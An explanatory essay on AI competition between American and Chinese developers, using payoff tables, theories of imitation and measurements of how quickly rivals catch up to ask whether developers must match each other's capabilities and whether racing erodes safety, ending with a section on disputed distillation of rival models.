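# Whether AI competitors must match each other's capabilities, and what racing does to safety

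## The two claims and the background they need

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come mainly from the United States and China. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their main Chinese rivals are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baidu and Tencent. The two governments compete as well. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the US government used the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan.

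Companies compete for customers, investors' money and the few researchers who know how to train very large models, some of whom have had offers worth millions of dollars. Governments compete for military strength, and some of their advisers want them to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace such advice to the belief that whoever first controls AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other state. It is less clear whether China acts on the same belief. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, the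 stage beyond AGI.

A race for decisive advantage ends when one competitor gains it, but competition for customers can continue indefinitely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI development may be a perpetual race of this second kind, in which the aim is to stay ahead. Races also differ in who competes. In the simulation games behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), some races were strictly between companies, some between companies backed by states, and some directly between states.

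Two claims about this competition are often made together. The matching claim is that once one company or state has a new capability (something an AI system can do, such as writing software or finding security flaws), its rivals must acquire it too or lose their place in the market or their security. The safety-erosion claim is that competition makes developers less careful than they would be if they decided jointly. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a popular argument that combines the two: "if we don't build it, they will, so we cannot stop, although we would like to." The first half is the matching claim. The final clause reflects the safety-erosion claim, since it implies that the builders are moving faster than they would all choose to.

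Neither claim implies the other. When a rival releases a new medicine, drug companies hurry to develop a competing one, but they still run clinical trials. Askell and her co-authors ask why these companies have not raced to the bottom on safety when speed is so valuable to them. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market make a drug company pay for its own safety failures. Rivals can therefore match each other safely, and can even cooperate on safety while competing on everything else.

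In the reverse case, fear of a rival can make a developer less careful even when neither is matching the other's capabilities. A leading developer might shorten its safety tests because it believes a rival is a month behind, when the rival is two years behind or has no plan to build such a system at all. A developer with no real or imagined rivals might drop the same tests to save money, but that needs a different explanation.

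### Harm to others, and the race to the bottom

The usual explanation is an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people other than the decision-maker. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. The fault endangered buyers, who could punish the company by going elsewhere next time, but it also endangered pedestrians, who weren't customers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to non-customers because they bear so little of it themselves. There are many examples in AI, such as a biased pretrial assessment program that harms defendants but is sold to the court.

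So care can fall short for two reasons at once. Even if frontier developers decided together, they might take less care than the public would want, because the public would bear much of the damage. If they compete, they might take even less. The safety-erosion claim concerns only this further reduction. An agreement among the developers could reverse it but would not remove the externality, which needs a remedy from outside the industry, such as liability law or regulation.

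A race to the bottom is a process in which each competitor lowers a standard because the others have lowered it or may do so. The idea comes from American company law. The phrase is often credited to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the 1933 U.S. Supreme Court case *Liggett v. Lee*, though the passage writers cite says only that the race "was one not of diligence, but of laxity". Brandeis was describing how American states competed for the revenue from chartering companies. The big industrial states had limited how large a company could grow and what it could do, and New Jersey offered easier terms. New York loosened its own law in 1890 and revised it further in 1892 and 1901. In 1892 its governor also approved a special charter for General Electric, on the ground that the firm would otherwise go to New Jersey. These changes did little good, since the seven largest trusts of 1904 were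 all New Jersey corporations. In 1974 the law professor William Cary made Brandeis's argument again, this time about Delaware.

On Brandeis's account, the industrial states gave up their limits because keeping them seemed futile, even though they still believed in them. That motive distinguishes a race to the bottom from a change of mind, but it is hard to observe from outside. The charter trade differs from AI in that states copied the lax rule itself, so matching a rival meant lowering the standard. AI developers copy a capability, and any loss of care is a by-product of their hurry, so in AI one of the two claims can be true without the other.

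### One payoff table, two games

Whether hurrying makes competitors less careful depends on what each side stands to gain, and a small table can show how. Understanding the table requires one idea from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would sit alone. Game theory can identify these stable outcomes, but it doesn't determine which one the friends will reach, and a stable outcome isn't necessarily one they will like.

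Now let two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A does better by being fast in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore go fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. The thought experiment dates from work at the RAND think tank in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

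Trusting B does not give A a reason to be careful. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to A, and being fast is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Being fast is worth exactly 1 more at every value of p, even when A is certain that B will be careful.

Now suppose haste may cause a disaster that also hurts the hasty developer, so the payoff for being fast alone drops from 4 to 2.5.

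| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A is fast** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by being careful if B is careful (3 rather than 2.5), but still does better by being fast if B is fast (2 rather than 1). Each side wants to do what the other does, so this is a coordination game, and mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria. Writers on AI call this version a trust dilemma or a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can either catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. If p is the probability A assigns to B being careful, being careful is A's better choice when 1 + 2p exceeds 2 + 0.5p, that is, when p is more than two-thirds.

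The risk of disaster changes the game once it lowers the expected payoff for being fast alone below 3. If a disaster merely wiped out the gain, its probability would have to exceed 25 percent, which is high. If it counted as −10 on the same scale, a probability of about 7 percent would be enough. The table is also crude because a disaster would presumably lower the payoffs in the other cells. If two fast developers each ended up with less than 1, being careful would be the better reply even to a fast rival, and the problem would disappear.

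Even a terrible race may not give the racers a reason to stop, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables show. They start from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 each for joint restraint, 2 each for a joint race and 0 for the side left behind. To account for catastrophic risk, they cut the joint race from 2 to 1. This change alone makes the outcome worse but leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, since 1 is still better than 0. The incentive changes when they also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, on the ground that a lead in AI may not bring domination if rivals can steal the model or sabotage the project. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs racing only ties with restraint against a restrained rival and is still better against a racing one. Their case needs the payoff for racing alone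 to fall slightly further, so that a developer expects racing to leave it worse off even if everyone else holds back.

The safety-erosion claim is also false in a game that game theorists call Deadlock, where the players prefer speed both individually and jointly. Competition then makes them no less safe than they would jointly choose to be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs with this ordering in each round, where two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, however, unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of surviving. Mutual speed therefore becomes the worse outcome once the risk passes about 13 percent. Below that level, the players would choose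 speed even if they decided together, and any harm to outsiders would be an externality.

The difference between the two tables matters most for remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to be careful even when the other keeps its own. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine or a licence that a careless developer can lose. Repetition can also help, since a player who expects to meet the same rival again has reason to fear retaliation. A coordination game may need only assurance that the other side will be careful. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to superintelligence is a coordination game, and that inspection could therefore be enough without strong penalties. Inspection would leave the payoffs unchanged, but on this argument no state gains by defecting when its rival can see it. Inspection would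 not have to be perfect. The paper assigns each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is better than one in nine.

That threshold depends entirely on how bad one thinks a race would be, and assurance is hard to get when the relevant work happens inside a company. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which responds to that year's calls to slow down, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities. Anyone designing a remedy is safer assuming a prisoner's dilemma, because any change to the payoffs or to trust that solves it would also solve a Stag Hunt, but the reverse is not true. The risk is that they may demand enforcement that nobody can supply and dismiss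 an agreement that would have held without it.

Different parts of the competition may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. This division may be too neat, since a developer rarely makes the two choices separately. Spending a month on testing delays the developer by a month, and the 2013 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman is based on this trade-off between safety and speed.

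### What would count as evidence

Good evidence for the matching claim would be a developer that changed its plans because of a rival's release, together with signs that developers that did not follow lost customers, funding or security. Similar products appearing a few weeks apart are not enough, because several companies may already have been working on the same idea. A company that declined to follow and kept its position would count against the claim.

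Testing the safety-erosion claim requires comparing how developers behave under more and less competition. A rushed release is weak evidence, since a monopolist might have rushed it too. Better evidence would be developers taking less care as rivals draw closer, with other things roughly equal, and more care again when those rivals accept the same restraint. Internal records that tie a shortened test to a competitor's launch date would be stronger still, as would a developer's refusal to adopt a burdensome precaution alone, followed by its acceptance of a binding rule that imposes the precaution on everyone.

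## Why a rival's new capability creates pressure to match it

The political scientist Allan Dafoe defines competitive pressure as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with a little more effort when its rival's effort is held fixed. In a lottery there is no such pressure, because effort makes no difference. The pressure is very low for a competitor so far ahead or behind that more effort would hardly matter. It is high when rivals are close and effort reliably produces better results.

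A simple curve with this shape is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x − y))), where p is the competitor's chance of winning, x is its effort, y is its rival's effort, and s is how strongly effort affects that chance. The slope with respect to x is s × p × (1 − p). If s is 0.1, one more unit of effort adds about 2.5 percentage points to p when p is 50 percent, but only 0.9 points when p is 90 percent and 0.1 points when p is 99 percent. A follower with a 1 percent chance also gains 0.1 points, so it has as little reason to try harder as the leader does.

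A rival's new capability can raise or lower the pressure to match it. When it brings a follower level with the leader, both have more to gain from extra effort. But a follower may give up if the new capability puts the leader out of reach, and Dafoe expects some competitors to drop out as a contest intensifies. His definition also assumes that somebody wins. If AI development is a perpetual race, as Askell and her co-authors suggested it might be, "winning" has to mean something like holding the largest market share at a given time.

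### When a competitor is forced to follow

Matching a capability is usually a yes-or-no decision, and a competitor is forced to match when every alternative would cost it more. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and its rival releases a model that writes much better software. If the firm would lose 30 by abstaining and can match the model for 20, it keeps 80 by matching and only 70 by abstaining, so it matches. If abstaining would lose it only 10, it keeps 90 and is better off not matching.

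The words "whatever else it did" matter because a firm may have options besides matching and abstaining. The same firm might rent its rival's model and build its own product on top. If renting cost 12 and the firm still lost 5 in sales, it would end up with 83, which is better than matching. A large loss from abstaining doesn't force a firm to match if it can avoid most of that loss more cheaply.

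The example also assumes that a late copy wins back the full 30. If it won back only half, the firm would be spending 20 to save 15. At these prices, a copy is worth building only if it recovers more than two-thirds of the loss. First-mover advantage, the lasting gain from being first to build or release something, therefore makes every developer more eager to be first but weakens the case for following a rival that has already released. A developer that expects a strong first-mover advantage will feel the pressure before its rival's release rather than after it.

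### What a developer loses by abstaining

The size and timing of the loss depend on what the developer stands to lose. Customers can leave quickly, because a software company that pays for a model by the request can often switch to another provider with small changes to its code. It can also turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) lists keeping customers away from these cheaper models among the things OpenAI and Anthropic must do to earn back what they spend.

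Switching AI agents is harder for users whose current agent has learned their habits and preferences. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point to the lost personalisation, the work of training a new system and the disruption to connected applications. These obstacles slow the loss of customers from a developer that has fallen behind, but they also make lost customers harder to win back and do nothing to attract new ones. If the developer waits too long to catch up, most of the market may have settled with its rivals.

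Customers also supply data. Their prompts, corrections and preferences help a developer fine-tune its model (train it further for particular uses), and a better model attracts more customers, who supply more data. Choi and colleagues call this a data feedback loop. They cite a 2024 report in which Portugal's competition authority emphasised the value of rare requests, which a developer cannot easily foresee and must learn about from users. A developer that declines to match a rival's new capability loses little through this loop in the first month, but its disadvantage grows as long as the leader has more users.

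It is unclear how strong the loop is. Choi and colleagues use it to motivate a mathematical model of when firms release AI, but they do not measure it. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that such loops are weaker when rivals can get the same data or when learning soon levels off. If a model learns most of what it can from its first million corrections, a latecomer can nearly catch up with a million corrections of its own, which is much easier than matching the leader's number of users.

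The loss from not matching a rival could grow fastest in research, because a developer's best model can help it write code and run experiments for the next one. If the leader's model lets its researchers do twelve months' work in ten, they finish two months before a rival without such a model. If each new model shortens the work again, the gap widens every year, even if no customers switch. The time saved would be smaller if experiments were delayed mainly by a shortage of chips rather than programmers. Choi and colleagues argue that this process has begun, citing Google's 2024 statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. That shows Google's engineers were using AI, but not how much sooner its next model arrived.

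Anthropic stated this pressure more directly in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public, which it submitted in October 2026. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. This is close to the claim that AI competitors must match each other's capabilities. However, companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every serious danger to their business, and Anthropic also wants investors to support its plan. The filing is good evidence of what the company intends to do, but weaker evidence of what would happen if it abstained.

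### Investors, staff and armies

Frontier developers also need computing power, which they can't buy without investors or a very profitable parent company. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Between January and July, Amazon, Google and Meta each raised their spending forecasts for the year by at least $10 billion. By October, the combined forecast for the four companies was $720–740 billion. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

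These figures don't show whether the four companies are matching each other or responding to the same rise in demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon, so these three could have built at the same time without trying to match each other.

Shareholders were not clearly asking for more spending either. Kitson (2026), *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, reports that shares in American technology giants fell sharply on October 30, after a week of results that had made investors doubt whether the spending could last. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that they would continue anyway. One day's fall is thin evidence, and investors might have punished a company even more for cutting its spending. Still, it is hard to argue that shareholders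 were forcing these three companies to spend when so many were selling because of that spending.

OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors' expectations. Mills reports that both are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they need to keep offering better models to justify those valuations. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, and infers that frontier developers must outpace their competitors to profit from that spending. That doesn't quite follow, since a growing market can keep several companies profitable, including some that are a little behind. But Choi and colleagues argue that frontier models are becoming so much more expensive that a market of any given size has room for fewer and fewer developers. A developer that misses one round of investment may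 then be unable to afford the next.

Researchers can leave a developer faster than it can build a data centre, and they take what they know to their next employer. Those who want to work on the best models with the most chips have a reason to leave a developer that stops competing. But racing can also drive researchers away. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, and told Mills that people at AI companies keep having "conflicted feelings" and asking each other whether they should stop. A developer that declined to match a rival would probably lose some researchers and attract others, and it is not obvious which group would be larger or more useful.

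For a state, the possible loss is its security, and the timing is much less predictable. A country with outdated weapons may lose nothing for decades if nobody attacks it, and then lose a war in weeks. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that military AI so far makes up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget, and that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", not an arms race. On this view, a military that buys the same AI as its rival must also reorganise itself to use it before it has matched that rival. Scharre expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, where attacks already happen at machine speed and don't depend on fuel or ships. The 1 percent figure probably understates the competition, though, since private companies pay for most of the development of the underlying models.

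### Three theories of copying

Scholars explained why competitors come to resemble each other long before the AI industry existed. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that because no higher authority protects states, a state that looks after itself less well than others do puts itself in danger. States therefore imitate the most successful among them, especially in weapons, and the leading powers grow alike even when their ideologies are opposed.

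Applied to AI, Waltz's theory predicts that the United States and China will end up with similar military systems. It doesn't predict when, and it applies less to a small country that can rely on a strong ally. Waltz compared states to firms in a market, but reasoning from states back to firms is weaker because firms have an authority above them. A government can fine a reckless company or ban a product for all competitors at once, and no one can reliably do that to a great power.

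Dafoe began from an older argument about technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. Many historians and sociologists rejected it because they looked closely at how inventions developed and found competing plans and many dead ends. Some also saw "we have no choice" as an excuse. In a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, Dafoe replied that both sides can be right at different scales. A group can choose how to use a technology for a while, but if another group gains an advantage from it, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the second. In Dafoe's view, this pressure comes from "military–economic competition" rather than from the technology itself.

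Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. By his account, they gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns until the skill died out. Historians dispute how thoroughly the guns disappeared, but the argument holds as long as Japan fell far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn every industrial skill it could from the West. Dafoe says Japan was free to choose only as long as the West chose not to force it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had given Japan more time, and that a people on the open steppe would have had far less.

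This suggests that an AI developer can decline to match a rival for as long as something protects it, such as cash reserves, another profitable business or a home market closed to foreigners. It also predicts that only capabilities that give a real advantage will spread this way. Dafoe chose Japan because the case is unusually clear-cut, but that limits how well it represents other cases. He acknowledges that most societies see the danger coming and react before anyone sends warships, and that some copy their neighbours because they admire them. It is then hard to tell whether competition itself or only a belief in it drives their behaviour. The same difficulty arises when AI companies prepare for capabilities that no rival has yet built.

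In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that organisations in an established field grow more alike even as they try to change. They doubt that competition is the main cause and describe three others, which can spread a practice even if it doesn't improve performance. One is pressure from governments and others on whom the organisations depend. Another is imitation, because copying a respected organisation is a safe choice when managers don't know what works. The third is professional training, because people with the same education and contacts bring the same ideas to every employer.

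The AI industry has all three causes. Its companies rely on a few investors and chip suppliers, can't be sure which research will succeed, and hire each other's researchers. DiMaggio and Powell's theory therefore predicts that developers will copy each other even when copying loses money. In 2023 Google Cloud's chief, Thomas Kurian, described something similar as a fear of missing out, the feeling that "I need to be in generative AI for generative AI's sake."

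All three theories predict similar AI systems, but they differ on what happens to a competitor that does not copy the others. If Waltz and Dafoe are right, that competitor should eventually suffer for it. If the copying is mostly imitation, it should often do no worse than the others, and it will have saved the cost of copying.

### Survival or growth

In the earlier example, the firm that abstained was poorer but not bankrupt, since it still earned 70 a year. It was "forced" to match only in the sense that it would earn more by matching. People who say that AI companies have no choice usually mean something stronger, that a company would not survive if it abstained. That would be true of this firm only if its costs were above 70 a year. If it had signed contracts that cost it 75 a year, abstaining would ruin it and matching would save it, even though its rival and its customers had done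 nothing different.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta earn large profits from businesses other than AI. For most of them, falling behind in AI would slow growth for years before it threatened their existence. Google may be the exception, because people can ask a chatbot the questions they used to type into its search engine.

Anthropic has no such business to fall back on, but Mowshowitz reports that it has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. That would let it stop matching its rivals for a long time if it hadn't also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times the cash it holds. It can pay for that only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep supplying money, and both probably depend on staying near the frontier.

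Anthropic chose to make those commitments because it expected to grow. Growth was a preference when it signed the contracts, but has since become closer to a condition of survival. Some of the pressure on a developer is therefore of its own making, even if it signed partly out of fear that rivals would take the chips first. A company that only prefers to grow can hold back by giving up some of that growth, but one that has already promised the money may also need its suppliers to renegotiate.

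## How fast rivals catch up, and who does not follow

Rivals usually reach the level of a leading AI model two to ten months after its release, depending on who measures the gap and which tests they use. Most measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own servers, with open-weight models. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison also roughly measures the gap between the two countries' companies. These figures leave little doubt that rivals follow, but it is harder to tell whether they had to, because that depends on what happened to the companies that didn't.

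### How far behind the pursuers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well and when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

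By December 3 Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, because a published model's score stays fixed and the model falls another day behind every day until a better one replaces it. If a follower publishes a new model every 120 days, each 64 days behind on arrival, its lag will swing between 64 and 184 days and average 124. It could accurately be described as two months behind, based on its lag at release, or four months behind, based on its average lag. The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot was already renting out K3.1 Pro on October 23, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so a customer who didn't need the weights waited only 52 days.

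The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. The lag for any single model is much less certain. Epoch gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The lower end is below the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and the upper end is above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The true lag is probably less uncertain than this range implies, because the intervals for other models also extend upwards and all the scores presumably share some of the same error.

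The choice of tests can double the measured gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, used 17 sets of test questions and found open models four to six months behind where the questions were public, but eight to ten months behind where they were private. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, public questions may leak into the training data, or private tests may cover different skills. Epoch's trial of six models on tasks from its own office also suggests a wider gap on private tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, the kind on which the closed models did best.

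It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that it shrank from nearly ten months around December 2024 to between two and three and a half months, whereas the LessWrong post puts the smallest gap in January 2025. The disagreement comes partly from two DeepSeek models released a month apart. V3 was almost ten months behind by the paper's measure, and R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's. A trend will show rapid catching up if it starts with V3, but probably not if it starts with R1.

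In cybersecurity the followers seem to be further back. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, against 157 for GPT-5.4 (March) and 162 for GPT-5.5 (April). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 had also been out for at least a month by then, so its lag at release was shorter.

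Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a Claude model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model that can hack may still stall if it loses track of a long plan.

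All of these methods compare public releases, so they leave out whatever the leaders keep private. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader holds back a finished model for two months, its pursuers will appear two months closer than they are.

Closed developers fall behind one another too. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's general index, three points below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mantell and Stewart say this was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Google had therefore been further behind for about eight months and was still one of the main developers. A company with Google's money can evidently survive a gap of that length.

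### From first release to imitation

A single score can't show which capabilities the followers copied, so the table gives dates for four that one company introduced, or at least made prominent, and others then offered.

| Capability | Early release | Later releases by rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 |
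| Searching the web and writing a research report | Google Deep Research, December 2024 | OpenAI, February 2025; Anthropic, April 2025 |
| Writing and running code from the command line | Anthropic's Claude Code, February 2025 | OpenAI's Codex CLI, April 2025; Google's Gemini CLI, June 2025; Alibaba's Qwen Code, July 2025 |
| Building complete software attacks without help | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by September 2026 |

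Raschka's 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 go back exactly to September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Moonshot launched a similar feature only a month after o1-preview, in a version of its chatbot that it promoted as able to "think and reflect", which Jiang describes in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*. But it took another three months for an open-weight model to reach a similar score.

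OpenAI's release may not have caused all of this. In August 2024, a month before o1-preview, researchers at Google DeepMind co-wrote a study of giving models more computing time per answer, so Google was already working on the idea. The research agents are better evidence that rivals watch each other, if only because OpenAI gave its product the same name as Google's. Within a day of OpenAI's launch, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had built a free imitation. It answered 55 percent of the questions on a standard test correctly, compared with 67 percent for the original. However, it ran on OpenAI's own o1 model, so the engineers had copied only the software around the model.

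Rivals gained the ability to attack software through both copying and independent work. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, too soon for OpenAI to have copied it, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Z.ai's model came later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) present it as the spread that Anthropic had expected when it limited access to Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in portraying a Chinese rival as dangerous, but Epoch's scores for the two models are also fairly close, at 160 and 165.

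### Matching a result and matching a method

A company matches a rival's result when its model can do what the rival's model does. It matches the method when it can also produce the next such model by itself. Only a follower that matches the method can take the lead, and each way knowledge spreads between companies gives followers a different mix of results and methods.

Developers can learn methods from their rivals' published research. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek's paper on R1 described having the model attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct attempts. Any developer could then try the same method. Moonshot went further in July 2026. The Decoder reports that it released Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and some of the software it uses to run models efficiently. After Google published the code of Gemini CLI, Alibaba adapted it for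 Qwen Code in about a month.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which methods failed. In June 2025 Meta hired Trapit Bansal, one of the people behind o1, to work on reasoning models. By April 2026 Meta had a model, Muse Spark, that Epoch scores about level with Anthropic's best from two months earlier. Bansal alone can't explain that result, since Meta also hired many other researchers and spent enormous sums on chips.

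Hardware improvements spread among rivals because they share suppliers. Nvidia sells the same chips to most American developers, so a faster chip helps all of them at roughly the same time, and Anthropic rents chips that its rival Google designed. Chinese developers have much less computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

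But following takes less computing power than leading. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months with about an eleventh of the computing power. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor to change the conclusion. Part of the saving comes from general progress in training methods, which also benefits the leaders. Another part may come from the leaders' models.

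### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The written reasoning that leads to an answer is especially useful for this, which is one reason OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning.

DeepSeek measured the advantage using its own model, R1, as the teacher. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba by trial and error, and another on examples that R1 had produced. The first solved 47 percent of a set of hard competition math problems, and the second solved 73 percent. Companies ordinarily use their own models as teachers in this way, and the dispute is about those that use a rival's model against its terms of service.

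In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, which came during MiniMax's campaign. If this is accurate, it is very direct evidence of a company changing its plans because of a rival's release. The same month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee.

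DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when the journal *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though its training data came from the web and could have included text written by OpenAI's models. Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, replied that Anthropic had itself taken training data on a massive scale, and Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. That may weaken Anthropic's standing to complain, but it doesn't show whether the copying took place. The evidence for the copying comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic used the episode to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

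Even if all the numbers are right, they don't show how much distillation contributed. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1 into small models, and could hardly account for a frontier model. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges could have contributed much more.

Distillation should in principle leave gaps in a model's abilities, because the model learns only from the answers that someone collected. Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked like an example in July 2026. It scored close to the leading American models on popular tests, but Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 percent on an official British and American hacking test, where the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap, which is plausible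 because American companies block many requests for attack software, leaving fewer answers to copy. But three months later Moonshot's next model was close to the frontier in hacking too, so whatever had held K3 back was not a lasting obstacle.

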